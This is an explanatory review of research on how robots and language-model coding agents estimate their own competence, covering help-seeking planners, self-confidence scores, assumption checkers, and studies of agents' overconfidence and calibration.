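The contextual planner came first because it used the operator much less, although it earned the lowest mission reward of the four. Its lead over the original planner therefore depends on how much an operator's time is worth. If each unit of help had counted for less than about 40% of the assumed value, the original planner's behaviour in this test would have scored higher, but the contextual planner would then have asked for more help too. When the planners had to learn the operator's responses, the contextual one became level-optimal in every situation, while the original did so in only 78%.

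The other simulation involved a delivery vehicle with two remote operators, one with a reliable connection who was sometimes busy, and one who was always free but had an unstable connection and gave less consistent answers. The contextual planner had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, between 1% and 19% below the original planner's. The original planner eventually learned the right level for all its actions when the weather and time of day were fixed. When they varied, that share fell as low as 70%, and the original planner asked for help about twice as often as the contextual planner.

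The model assumes that the planner can always observe the operator's condition. A company can easily record whether an operator is busy or her connection is poor, but not whether she is distracted. Costen and colleagues' model allows for conditions that the planner cannot observe directly, but it chooses only who is in control and has no intermediate levels such as verified autonomy. With three operator conditions, the planner also has to learn up to three sets of responses for each manoeuvre, and already rare situations come up even less often in each condition.

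### What refinement cannot find

Basich and colleagues prove that refinement eventually makes every response predictable if the supervisor is consistent, the robot keeps returning to every situation, and its sensors or other data sources record every feature the supervisor uses. If a supervisor stops the robot on black ice that its sensors cannot detect, no unused feature will explain her responses. The planner may find a substitute, such as the temperature, much as the simulated robot used the time of day for pedestrian traffic. A substitute works only while it correlates with the missing feature, and the time of day would be a poor guide to pedestrian traffic during a university holiday. If the planner finds no substitute, it goes back to learning one level for both icy and dry pavements. Its developers would at least have a sign of the problem, because her responses would remain unpredictable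 after the planner had tried every feature. They could then add a sensor or keep a person in control in those situations.

A rare hazard may produce no such sign. In the example with four pull doors in 100, the planner can predict with 96% confidence that the supervisor won't intervene. If the planner expects her to be only 95% consistent, it will treat the four exceptions as mistakes, and the search for a missing feature will never start.

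It also won't start if the supervisor, like the planner, misses the ice, because she then approves every crossing and the planner finds nothing to explain. Basich and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could also signal when she lacks knowledge or confidence, prompting the system to gather more information. That would help with hazards she suspects, but not with those she has never thought of.

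The simulated tests could not show how often such gaps arise, because the researchers wrote the supervisors' rules using features that the simulated car or robot could record or had a substitute for. Real supervisors may respond to an engine noise or a pedestrian's expression. A robot that records slipping on the ice has evidence of the danger even if its supervisor approved the crossing. Robots can learn from such records to predict their own failures, including failures of their vision.

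## Robots that estimate their own chance of failure

Researchers have tried several ways for robots to estimate their chance of failure without waiting for a person to step in. A robot can learn which camera images tend to cause errors, simulate the task ahead and score the results, or check whether the conditions its algorithms depend on still hold. These methods can keep working when a robot acts unsupervised, but the planner of Basich and colleagues may stop learning.

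### Learning which images mislead a robot

A robot's vision software may mistake glare on a floor for an obstacle, or miss a glass door. In introspective perception, a second model learns to recognize images that the vision software is likely to get wrong. Cao, Gautam and colleagues describe two examples of such self-monitoring in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. Daftry and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how likely a given camera input was to make a robot fail. Kuhn and colleagues used data on a self-driving car's motion to predict disengagements, the moments when the car stops driving itself.

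Such models need examples of failure to learn from, and a robot that waits for people to intervene collects them slowly. Rabiee and Biswas's system IVOA (Introspective Vision for Obstacle Avoidance, 2019) instead uses software to compare the robot's stereo camera with a more reliable depth sensor during training. If the camera detects clear floor where the depth sensor measures a box, the software labels that patch of the image as a missed obstacle. If the camera detects an obstacle where there is only glare, the software labels the patch as a false alarm. The model learns to predict these errors from the image alone, so the robot can later drive without the depth sensor.

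In 2022 Rabiee, Basich and colleagues used predictions of vision errors to plan routes. Their planner learns how often these predicted errors lead to failures and accounts for that risk when comparing routes. Suppose a failure adds ten minutes. A four-minute route with a 20% chance of failure then takes 6 minutes on average, while a five-minute route with a 2% chance takes 5.2, so the robot should take the second route. The model predicts errors from a place's appearance rather than from past failures there, so it can predict trouble in a corridor the robot has never entered.

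The labels are only as reliable as the depth sensor. Black ice has the same shape as wet pavement, so the two sensors would agree and the training data would contain no error to learn from. A robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to its vision, such as a route too long for the time allowed.

### The five factors of machine self-confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a broader approach called factorized machine self-confidence. It divides a robot's assessment of its own competence into five factors:

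- **Intent:** has the robot correctly understood what its user wants?
- **Model:** does its model of the world predict what it actually observes?
- **Solver:** does its planner find good enough plans within that model?
- **Outcomes:** are those plans likely to produce acceptable results?
- **Experience:** how well has it done on similar tasks before?

A robot can score high on one factor and low on another. For example, a robot attempting a perfectly specified task for the first time would score high on intent and low on experience. Cao and colleagues object that nobody has a systematic method for assessing all the factors and combining them into one estimate. Israelsen and colleagues work out two of the factors in detail, outcomes and the solver.

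The main example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang, which will steal the doughnuts if it catches the truck. The truck loses 100 points for every time step it spends on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. Before each run, a dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software must decide whether to send the truck.

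### How outcome assessment scores a task

The user first sets the worst result that would still be acceptable. The robot then simulates the task many times with its planned way of acting, and measures how far each result lies above or below that minimum. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting results below it as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. The score is

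(U − L) / (U + L).

It ranges from −1, when every simulated result falls short, to 1, when every result exceeds the minimum.

The top of this fraction is the mean result minus the minimum acceptable result, and the bottom is the average distance of the results from that minimum. If two tasks have the same acceptable mean, the task whose results fall further below the minimum therefore gets the lower score.

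Suppose a robot has to make a delivery by noon, so the minimum is zero minutes early. One route always gets it there 10 minutes early. Another gets it there 25 minutes early or 5 minutes late with equal probability, which also averages 10 minutes early. The first route has no shortfall and scores 1. For the second, U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

The same score can hide a very different risk. On a third route, the robot arrives 12.6 minutes early 99% of the time, but breaks down in the remaining 1% and arrives 250 minutes late. The mean is again about 10 minutes early and the score is again 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and mention variants of the formula that can resolve it. One counts only how often results fall above or below the minimum, and another squares the distances before averaging:

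| Route | Basic score | Counting only successes and failures | Squaring the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes early | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 minutes early or 5 late, equally likely | 0.67 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 12.6 minutes early (99%) or 250 late (1%) | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.60 |

The squared version gives a low score to the rare four-hour delay, while the count of successes barely changes. Which measure is right depends on how much harm the delay does. It may hardly matter for a parcel, but it could make the delivery of a blood sample useless.

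Scores also depend heavily on the minimum. If the customer wants the parcel at least 12 minutes early, the score for the route that always arrives 10 minutes early drops from 1 to −1. The score for the route with two equally likely results drops only to −0.13, so that route becomes the better choice. Israelsen and colleagues suggest calculating the score for a range of minimums, which would show a user where the better choice changes.

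None of the scores is a probability, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean a 67% chance of success. Only the version that counts successes and failures converts directly into a probability. Its score equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, so a score of 0.98 means a 99% chance. Designers can test that probability for calibration or compare it with a threshold, such as the 10% chance of failure at which the delivery robot in the first section should call for help. The other versions need a separate rule for turning scores into decisions.

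Israelsen and colleagues argue for a separate score, even though a robot that plans by maximizing reward already calculates its expected total reward. They say that this average hides the spread of results, and that designers often adjust reward values until the robot behaves as they want, which leaves the totals with little meaning for a user. They also cite research showing that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. The basic score separates gains from losses but weights them equally, so it only partly matches human judgement.

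The researchers set the doughnut truck's minimum at zero points, which it meets if it reaches its destination within about ten time steps without meeting the gang. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it got through, so the score was below zero. The truck followed the best possible plan in its model, so the low score came from the difficulty of the task. On three other networks, the score rose with the number of escape routes, from no chance of success where the gang could always cut the truck off to high confidence where the truck had several ways to reach its destination.

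### Comparing a robot's planner with a better one

The best plan may take too long to compute on board. Solver quality measures how much the robot loses by using a faster planner. The natural comparison is with a slow, thorough planner that the developers trust, but the robot can't run that planner in the time it has.

Israelsen and colleagues avoid this problem by doing the slow work in advance. Developers solve a set of training tasks with the trusted planner, simulate its plans and record the rewards. They then train a model to predict these rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. When the robot gets a new task, it plans with the fast planner, simulates the result and compares the rewards with the model's prediction for the trusted planner.

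The score is 1 if the two planners do equally well. It falls towards 0 as the fast planner does worse and rises towards 2 as it does better. In symbols, it is

2 / (1 + e^(−5m)), with m = ±√(g/R) × h.

Here g is the gap between the two average rewards, and R is the range of rewards in the training tasks. The Hellinger distance h measures how little the two distributions of rewards overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The sign is positive when the fast planner does better. (The paper's printed equations reverse this sign and divide by 5 instead of multiplying, which doesn't fit its own example scores.)

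Suppose the trusted planner averages 100 points and the fast one 90, each with a standard deviation of 10. The Hellinger distance between them is 0.34. The fast planner scores 0.91 if rewards in training ranged over 1,000 points, but 0.63 if they ranged over only 50. It makes sense to treat a 10-point gap as minor when results vary by hundreds of points. But because R is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, a few extreme results in training can make a mediocre planner look nearly as good as the trusted one.

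The researchers also summarize each distribution by its mean and standard deviation alone. They admit that this can poorly describe the truck's rewards, which form two separate clusters, one for runs where it escapes and one for runs where the gang catches it.

### Simulating with the wrong model

A robot that estimates its chance of failure by simulating itself with a wrong model will be confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose its model leaves out ice and gives a 2% chance of failure for a delivery, but the true chance on an icy day is 40%. Ten thousand simulated deliveries would give an estimate of about 2%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. Running more simulations would shrink the margin of error but would not bring the estimate closer to 40%.

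A high solver score does not protect against errors in the model, because both planners use the same model. If that model omits the ice, the fast planner and the trusted one may both send the robot across the same frozen square, and the fast planner will score close to 1.

Israelsen and colleagues include a separate factor for the model in their framework because they recognize that competence often drops sharply when a design assumption fails. Outcome assessment and solver quality alone do not address this problem, so the robot also has to compare its predictions with what happens.

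### Reassessing a task when predictions fail

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed a way for a robot to measure the quality of its model while it works. They had reason to want accurate reports because, in earlier experiments, human operators made better decisions about when to rely on a robot if it reported its self-assessment before a navigation task, and both performance and trust improved. An operator who relies on such reports is at greater risk if conditions change after the robot's assessment.

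Before it sets off, the robot simulates the task, reports an outcome score and stores the position it expects to reach at each moment. Once a second during the task, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction. The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability that the model gives to results less likely than the one observed. If the model predicts that the robot will be 5 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot has covered only 3 metres, it is two standard deviations off and the surprise index is about 0.05.

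The robot calculates this index for each coordinate of its position and uses the lowest value as the measure of its model's quality. If that value falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new outcome score. Otherwise it keeps the previous score.

The researchers tested the measure with a small wheeled robot, in simulation and in a laboratory. In some runs, its model included a stretch of ground that disturbed its movement. In others, the same stretch was missing from the model, or an obstacle that the model didn't contain blocked the path. The laboratory versions used sandbags and a cardboard box. Average model quality over 20 runs of each kind was as follows:

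| | Accurate model | Unexpected rough ground | Unexpected obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Real robot | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The surprise index clearly dropped when the model was wrong, although by less on the real robot. Its high values for the accurate model suggest that the predictions were too vague. If the model's uncertainty were correct, the index would average about 0.5 for one coordinate, and the lowest value across several coordinates could not average more than that. Values near 0.9 mean that the robot was usually much closer to its predicted position than the model's uncertainty implied. Such vague predictions prevent false alarms but also cause the robot to miss small errors. With a standard deviation of 1 metre and a threshold of 0.05, the robot would reassess the task only when it was about 2 metres off, which is half the width of the test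 area.

In another 140 simulated runs, Conlon and colleagues varied the threshold. The robot met rough ground and then a wall, neither of which was in its original model. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which kept the score more current but took more computing time. Each comparison of positions took 0.003 seconds, while each reassessment took about 46 seconds. The robot was supposed to complete the task in 60 seconds of driving, and the researchers did not count reassessment toward that time. A robot on a real deadline would have to stop to reassess for most of the available time, or drive on with an outdated score.

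Each reassessment used only ten simulated runs. Even if all ten succeed and the simulator is perfect, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%.

These runs also give limited evidence about the robot's true competence. The researchers measured the error of the triggered scores by comparing them with the scores the robot would have given if it had simulated the task at every step. Both sets of scores came from the same simulator. The experiment shows that a robot can save computing time by reassessing only after a surprise, but not that its scores match how often it succeeds.

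### Detecting an error without knowing its cause

A surprise means the robot's model is wrong somewhere, but running a new simulation helps only if the robot can correct the model first. In the threshold experiment, the robot could sense the rough ground and the wall from up to 2 metres away and add them to its simulator. Its confidence fell when it reached the rough ground and dropped to almost zero at the wall, as it should have.

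Without such a sensor, reassessment can repeat the original mistake. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to cover 50 metres and normally moves at 1 metre per second. After 10 metres it reaches soft ground, which it cannot detect and which halves its speed for the rest of the way. After 20 seconds it has covered 15 metres instead of 20, so it simulates the task again. But the simulation still uses its normal speed and predicts a total time of 55 seconds, when the robot will actually need 90. The robot will keep predicting that it will arrive on time until 30 seconds have passed, although it was bound to be late once it reached the soft ground.

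Conlon and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their measure indicates when competence may have changed but not how. Even a visible obstacle can be hard to model correctly. A cardboard box and a concrete block may be the same size, but a robot can drive over the box more easily. They suggest that a supervisor could supply such details, but this would bring back some of the human help that self-assessment was meant to avoid.

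Frequent alarms could still be useful without a correct explanation. If the robot on soft ground keeps falling behind its predictions, it could hand over control instead of relying on each new score. The published method doesn't do this, because the surprise index triggers a new assessment but doesn't itself lower the score.

In a demonstration with the real robot, the researchers placed a box in its path on each of ten runs. The robot stopped, reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box by remote control and handed control back. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The demonstration shows that a robot can report both a loss of competence and its recovery, so that a person can take autonomy away and restore it within one task. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant and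 when to expect the box, so the demonstration doesn't show how well other operators would use them. Conlon and colleagues add that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt the supervisor to watch more closely without taking over, similar to supervised autonomy in the planner of Basich and colleagues.

The approach works best when problems build up gradually. A robot that falls behind schedule can detect many small deviations from its predictions before it fails, but a robot that steps on black ice may detect none before it falls.

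### Checking the assumptions behind the algorithms

Cao and colleagues look for signs of trouble that can appear before performance suffers. Every algorithm in a robot relies on assumptions, for example that the camera image is current, that the wheels turn at the commanded speed or that nothing else in the room moves. With assumption-alignment tracking, developers list these assumptions and write a checker for each one. To help catch problems that the list doesn't cover, they also write a few progress checkers, which track measures such as the robot's average speed or the share of the distance covered.

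The robot then predicts how long the task will take:

total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × η.

The factor η corrects the planner's estimate using past runs. The robot searches its records for moments when the checkers gave similar readings and notes how much longer than planned the rest of the task took each time. Closer matches get more weight. The chance of success is the total weight of the matches that predict completion within the time limit.

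Suppose a robot has 300 seconds for a task, has used 100 and plans to finish in another 100. It finds four similar past moments, in which the remaining work took 1, 1.5, 2.2 and 3 times as long as planned, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Applied to the current plan, these ratios give total times of 200, 250, 320 and 400 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 70%.

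This partly answers the objection about wrong models. The planner may assume good traction and a clear camera image, but η is based on what happened when those assumptions failed. If the robot has records of how long tasks took with a blurred camera, it doesn't need to simulate the blur accurately.

The researchers tested the method on three systems:

- a simulated robot that used an overhead camera to find its charger
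- a simulated robot in a grid maze, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction
- a real robot arm that had to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table within 300 seconds

For the charger task, the researchers varied the noise and distortion of the camera image and the speed and steering of the wheels. They trained the predictor on two layouts and tested it on two others, with 41 runs in each. The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four layouts. For the grid maze, they trained the predictor on robots with at most one wrong assumption about the maze and tested it on robots with two. For the arm, they used 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and altered the camera settings in two thirds of each set.

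By halfway through the allotted time, the predictor discriminated well between success and failure in all three cases. It did so much earlier for the charger task and the robot arm, because their cameras covered the whole scene and could reveal problems before the robot reached them. In the grid maze, the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings, so it had to explore before it could find out that its assumptions were wrong. Early in a task, assumption checkers generally discriminated better than progress checkers. The researchers evaluated discrimination more thoroughly than calibration, so the stated probabilities may still be inaccurate.

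### Changes that the training runs did not include

In separate trials, Cao and colleagues changed the conditions partway through a task. When they added noise to the camera image after 60 seconds of normal driving, the assumption checkers detected it immediately and the predicted chance of success fell. A predictor that used only progress checkers took much longer to react because the robot had made good progress until then. When the image was bad at first and then recovered, the assumption checkers again detected the change quickly, while the progress checkers continued to reflect the poor start.

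The results were much worse when the researchers simulated wheel damage so severe that the robot drove in circles whenever it tried to go straight. The checkers detected violations, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. Its training runs had included steering errors of up to 2 units in either direction, and the simulated damage caused an error of 4.5 units.

This happens partly because of how the method weights past runs. The robot always finds a nearest match, however different, and the weights always add up to 100%. If the closest records come from a robot that drifted slightly but still reached its charger, the method will predict success for a robot that can only drive in circles. Here the robot had evidence that something was wrong but no relevant experience of the consequences, so it still made a confident but incorrect prediction.

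One remedy would be to check how similar the nearest matches are and call for help if none is close enough. Cao and colleagues leave this to future work. The check would protect against unfamiliar readings, but not against a danger that leaves all the readings looking normal.

For the first minute of one run with the robot arm, a person moved each block away just before the gripper reached it. The checker meant to detect movement on the table did not work properly, and the training runs had not included this kind of interference. The predictor that used only assumption checkers kept forecasting success. The predictors that included progress checkers gave a high probability of failure after 30 to 40 seconds, because the arm kept trying without completing anything. Once the person stopped, the arm finished in less than 100 seconds, and the predictor that used both kinds of checker adjusted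 faster than the one that used only progress checkers.

The grid maze showed how one checker can offset another's correct warning. When the researchers added walls at step 15, one checker detected them at the next step and the predicted chance of success fell. The prediction recovered two steps later because the robot was still getting closer to its goal, which another checker treated as a sign of success. From about step 29, the robot kept hitting a wall. No assumption checker covered collisions, but a progress checker counted them and lowered the prediction.

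### How many assumptions to check

Israelsen and colleagues doubt that checking assumptions one by one is practical for complex robots. The number of assumptions can be enormous, designers cannot know in advance which will matter, and the checks could need more computing power than the robot's main algorithms. They add that a violated assumption may change the chance of success without deciding the outcome. The factor η largely addresses this last objection, since it estimates how much past violations slowed the robot, but the other objections still apply.

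Even for the simulated charger task, Cao and colleagues needed over 2,700 lines of code for the self-assessment, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's own algorithms. Some assumptions were too hard to check. For the robot arm, they found no good way to detect in real time whether the camera was properly calibrated.

Developers may not need every checker, because one fault often violates several assumptions. A noisy camera, for example, can make the wheels appear to malfunction. In the charger task, the sensor checkers alone discriminated well after only 5% of the task time, and they took much less programming than the full set. But all the faults in that test involved the camera or the wheels, so the same subset might do badly on a robot whose main problem is people moving things around.

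Overlapping checkers also make false alarms less harmful. During one run with the arm, slight changes in the room's lighting set off the checkers for brightness and for the appearance of the table. The checkers for missing and hidden blocks did not go off, the predictor still predicted success, and the arm finished in just under a minute. To reduce the work of writing checkers, the researchers suggest that suppliers of common robot software could list the assumptions their programs depend on and provide checkers for them. That would help with known assumptions, such as a flat table or a current camera image, but a delivery robot's list would omit ice if nobody had thought of it.

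## Language-model agents asked to predict their own success

Anyone can ask a language model for the probability that it will succeed, without any special preparation. The robots of Cao and colleagues could estimate their chance of success only after developers had written a checker for each assumption behind the robots' algorithms. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the practice of asking language models in 2022, when they tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents, whose success depends on a long series of actions such as reading files, editing code and running tests.

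Developers can ask an agent for an estimate before, during or after a task. An early estimate helps them decide whether to assign the task to the agent. One made during the task can help them decide whether to stop the agent or send a person to help, and one made afterwards can help them decide whether to accept the result or have somebody check it. In experiments with coding agents, later estimates were often no better than earlier ones, even though the agents had more information by then.

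### Estimates made before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task and asked how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt, warning that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. Separately, they had the model attempt each task. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

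Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish these tasks seemed to improve. Most Claude models were still worse at this than several of the Llama and GPT models, and those two families showed neither trend.

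Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment so that a model could not solve the task before predicting its own success. The results may therefore understate how well these models assess a task when they have time to reason about it.

Some evidence suggests that asking a model for its confidence before it answers reduces overconfidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.49 when it gave an answer and its confidence together, and 0.16 when it estimated how many of ten questions it could answer without answering them. Part of this improvement came from asking about ten questions at once, since GPT-4o's ECE was 0.31 when it answered all ten and then estimated how many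 it had got right. On easy questions there was little overconfidence to remove, and in high-school biology estimating without answering made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse.

### Learning from failed contracts

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, the model worked as a software contractor and received nine contract offers, one after another. Each contract paid $1 if the model's code passed every test and cost the model $1 if it failed. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Earlier offers and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat an earlier failure as a sign that it had been overconfident.

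The researchers built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced some tasks when testing GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A sequence of nine contracts has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through all 512. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, regardless of what had happened earlier in the sequence. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make no profit on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

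GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time on average.

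The models that improved did so mostly by declining more contracts, because their discrimination hardly changed. Suppose a model is offered ten contracts, five of which it can complete, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives a 90% chance of success to four of the solvable tasks and two of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to the remaining one solvable and three unsolvable tasks. If it accepts all ten, it makes nothing. If its failures then lead it to subtract 30 points from every estimate, the estimates become 60% and 40%. It now accepts only the six contracts rated 60%, completes four, fails two and earns $2. The order of the tasks hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.70.

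Declining more contracts helps a model only if it can tell, better than chance, which tasks it will complete. A model that ranks tasks at random will fail half of the contracts it accepts, however few it accepts.

The experiment also made the overall failure rate easier to learn than which tasks to avoid. A model that accepts every contract will fail four or five out of nine on average. That is enough to suggest that estimates of 90% are too high, but the model learns little about which kinds of task it tends to fail. It learns even less from a contract it declines, because it never finds out whether it would have succeeded. It also retains what it learns only while the earlier contracts remain in the conversation.

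### Why the choices were nearly rational

A contractor who stands to gain or lose $1 on a job, and who cares only about average profit, should accept the job whenever the chance of success is above 50%. A cautious contractor might require 70%. Both are rational if they apply their threshold consistently, but both will lose money on average if they believe their chance of success is 80% when it is really 30%.

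To test for consistency, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far. In each group, they found the threshold that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all of every model's decisions.

The researchers also calculated how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

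p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far and u is the value it places on that profit. If the threshold is 70% when w is zero, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing the first dollar then matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way, which explains why a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's estimates led to a much larger fall in the number of contracts it accepted. Many estimates that had been just above its threshold could drop just below it.

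The equation guarantees that every model will value more money above less if its threshold p is between 0 and 100%, because it makes each further dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the one before, which is always positive. This result is therefore not evidence of rationality, although Barkan and colleagues count it as such. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, but a model that accepts nearly everything will appear consistent almost automatically. The models also stated their estimates immediately before deciding, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree. The results still support the researchers' main conclusion that the poor decisions came mostly from estimates that were too high.

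### Estimates made during the task

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing program. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent they would judge it on the accuracy of these estimates rather than on solving the task. They tested ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on.

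All ten configurations were still overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. In the early steps, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which improved their discrimination. Later, their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. For several of them, discrimination recovered when they reviewed their finished work. Only four of the ten configurations discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first step, and reasoning gave no clear advantage.

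Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on harder tasks. They used 100 tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about 107 lines of code across four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could inspect the program but not run or change it.

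| Average predicted success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

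The estimates fell as the work progressed, but the drop was little indication of whether the work was going well. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Three quarters of the way through, these two models had AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.52, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.64. Stopping Opus 4.5's runs whenever its estimate dropped below some limit would have cut off nearly as large a share of the successful runs as of the failing ones. Opus 4.5 had become underconfident by the three-quarter mark, with an average estimate of 17%, which rose to 61% once the patch was finished.

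Anthropic's models became more confident as they worked in one experiment and less confident in the other. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy that was reading the record of the agent's work. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so these two experiments are not enough to tell whether that is the reason.

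*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long research tasks. It tested several established measures of uncertainty on five models ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The measures predicted failure poorly until the agent was 80–90% of the way through, and then improved sharply, too late for stopping a failing attempt to save much.

### Judging a finished patch

All three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues greatly overestimated their success, even after finishing the work. They predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Their errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

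| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before the task | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the task than in an ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer could see the finished patch. The 95% intervals overlap heavily; for Opus 4.5, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The difference went the same way for all three models, but even three independent comparisons would agree a quarter of the time by chance, and these three shared the same tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch did not clearly help.

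Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. For a task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. The model raised its estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked reasonable, but the patch failed.

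In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each overestimated both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, so a model's preference for its own work does not explain the overconfidence.

### Asking for bugs

In an ordinary review, the model judges whether a patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling it to look for bugs, missing cases and other flaws before estimating the patch's chance of success. In a task for the online catalogue Open Library, the patch was a one-line addition that failed. The ordinary review judged it sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding review found that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results and gave it 25%.

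On average, asking the models to find bugs cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. These reviews took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23. All three models remained overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

Lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves its calibration even if the reviewer finds nothing useful. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the search made it more pessimistic without helping it tell them apart. Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. For those two models, the search may have uncovered real faults, but with only 100 tasks the differences could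 be due to chance.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

A cheaper way to make a model less overconfident is to correct its estimates with a formula. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate x with

1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)).

The values a and b are those that best fit the known outcomes of a set of tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the formula lowered the ECE of the ordinary review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from asking for bugs. The paper doesn't describe testing the formula on separate tasks, so the error on new tasks would probably be larger.

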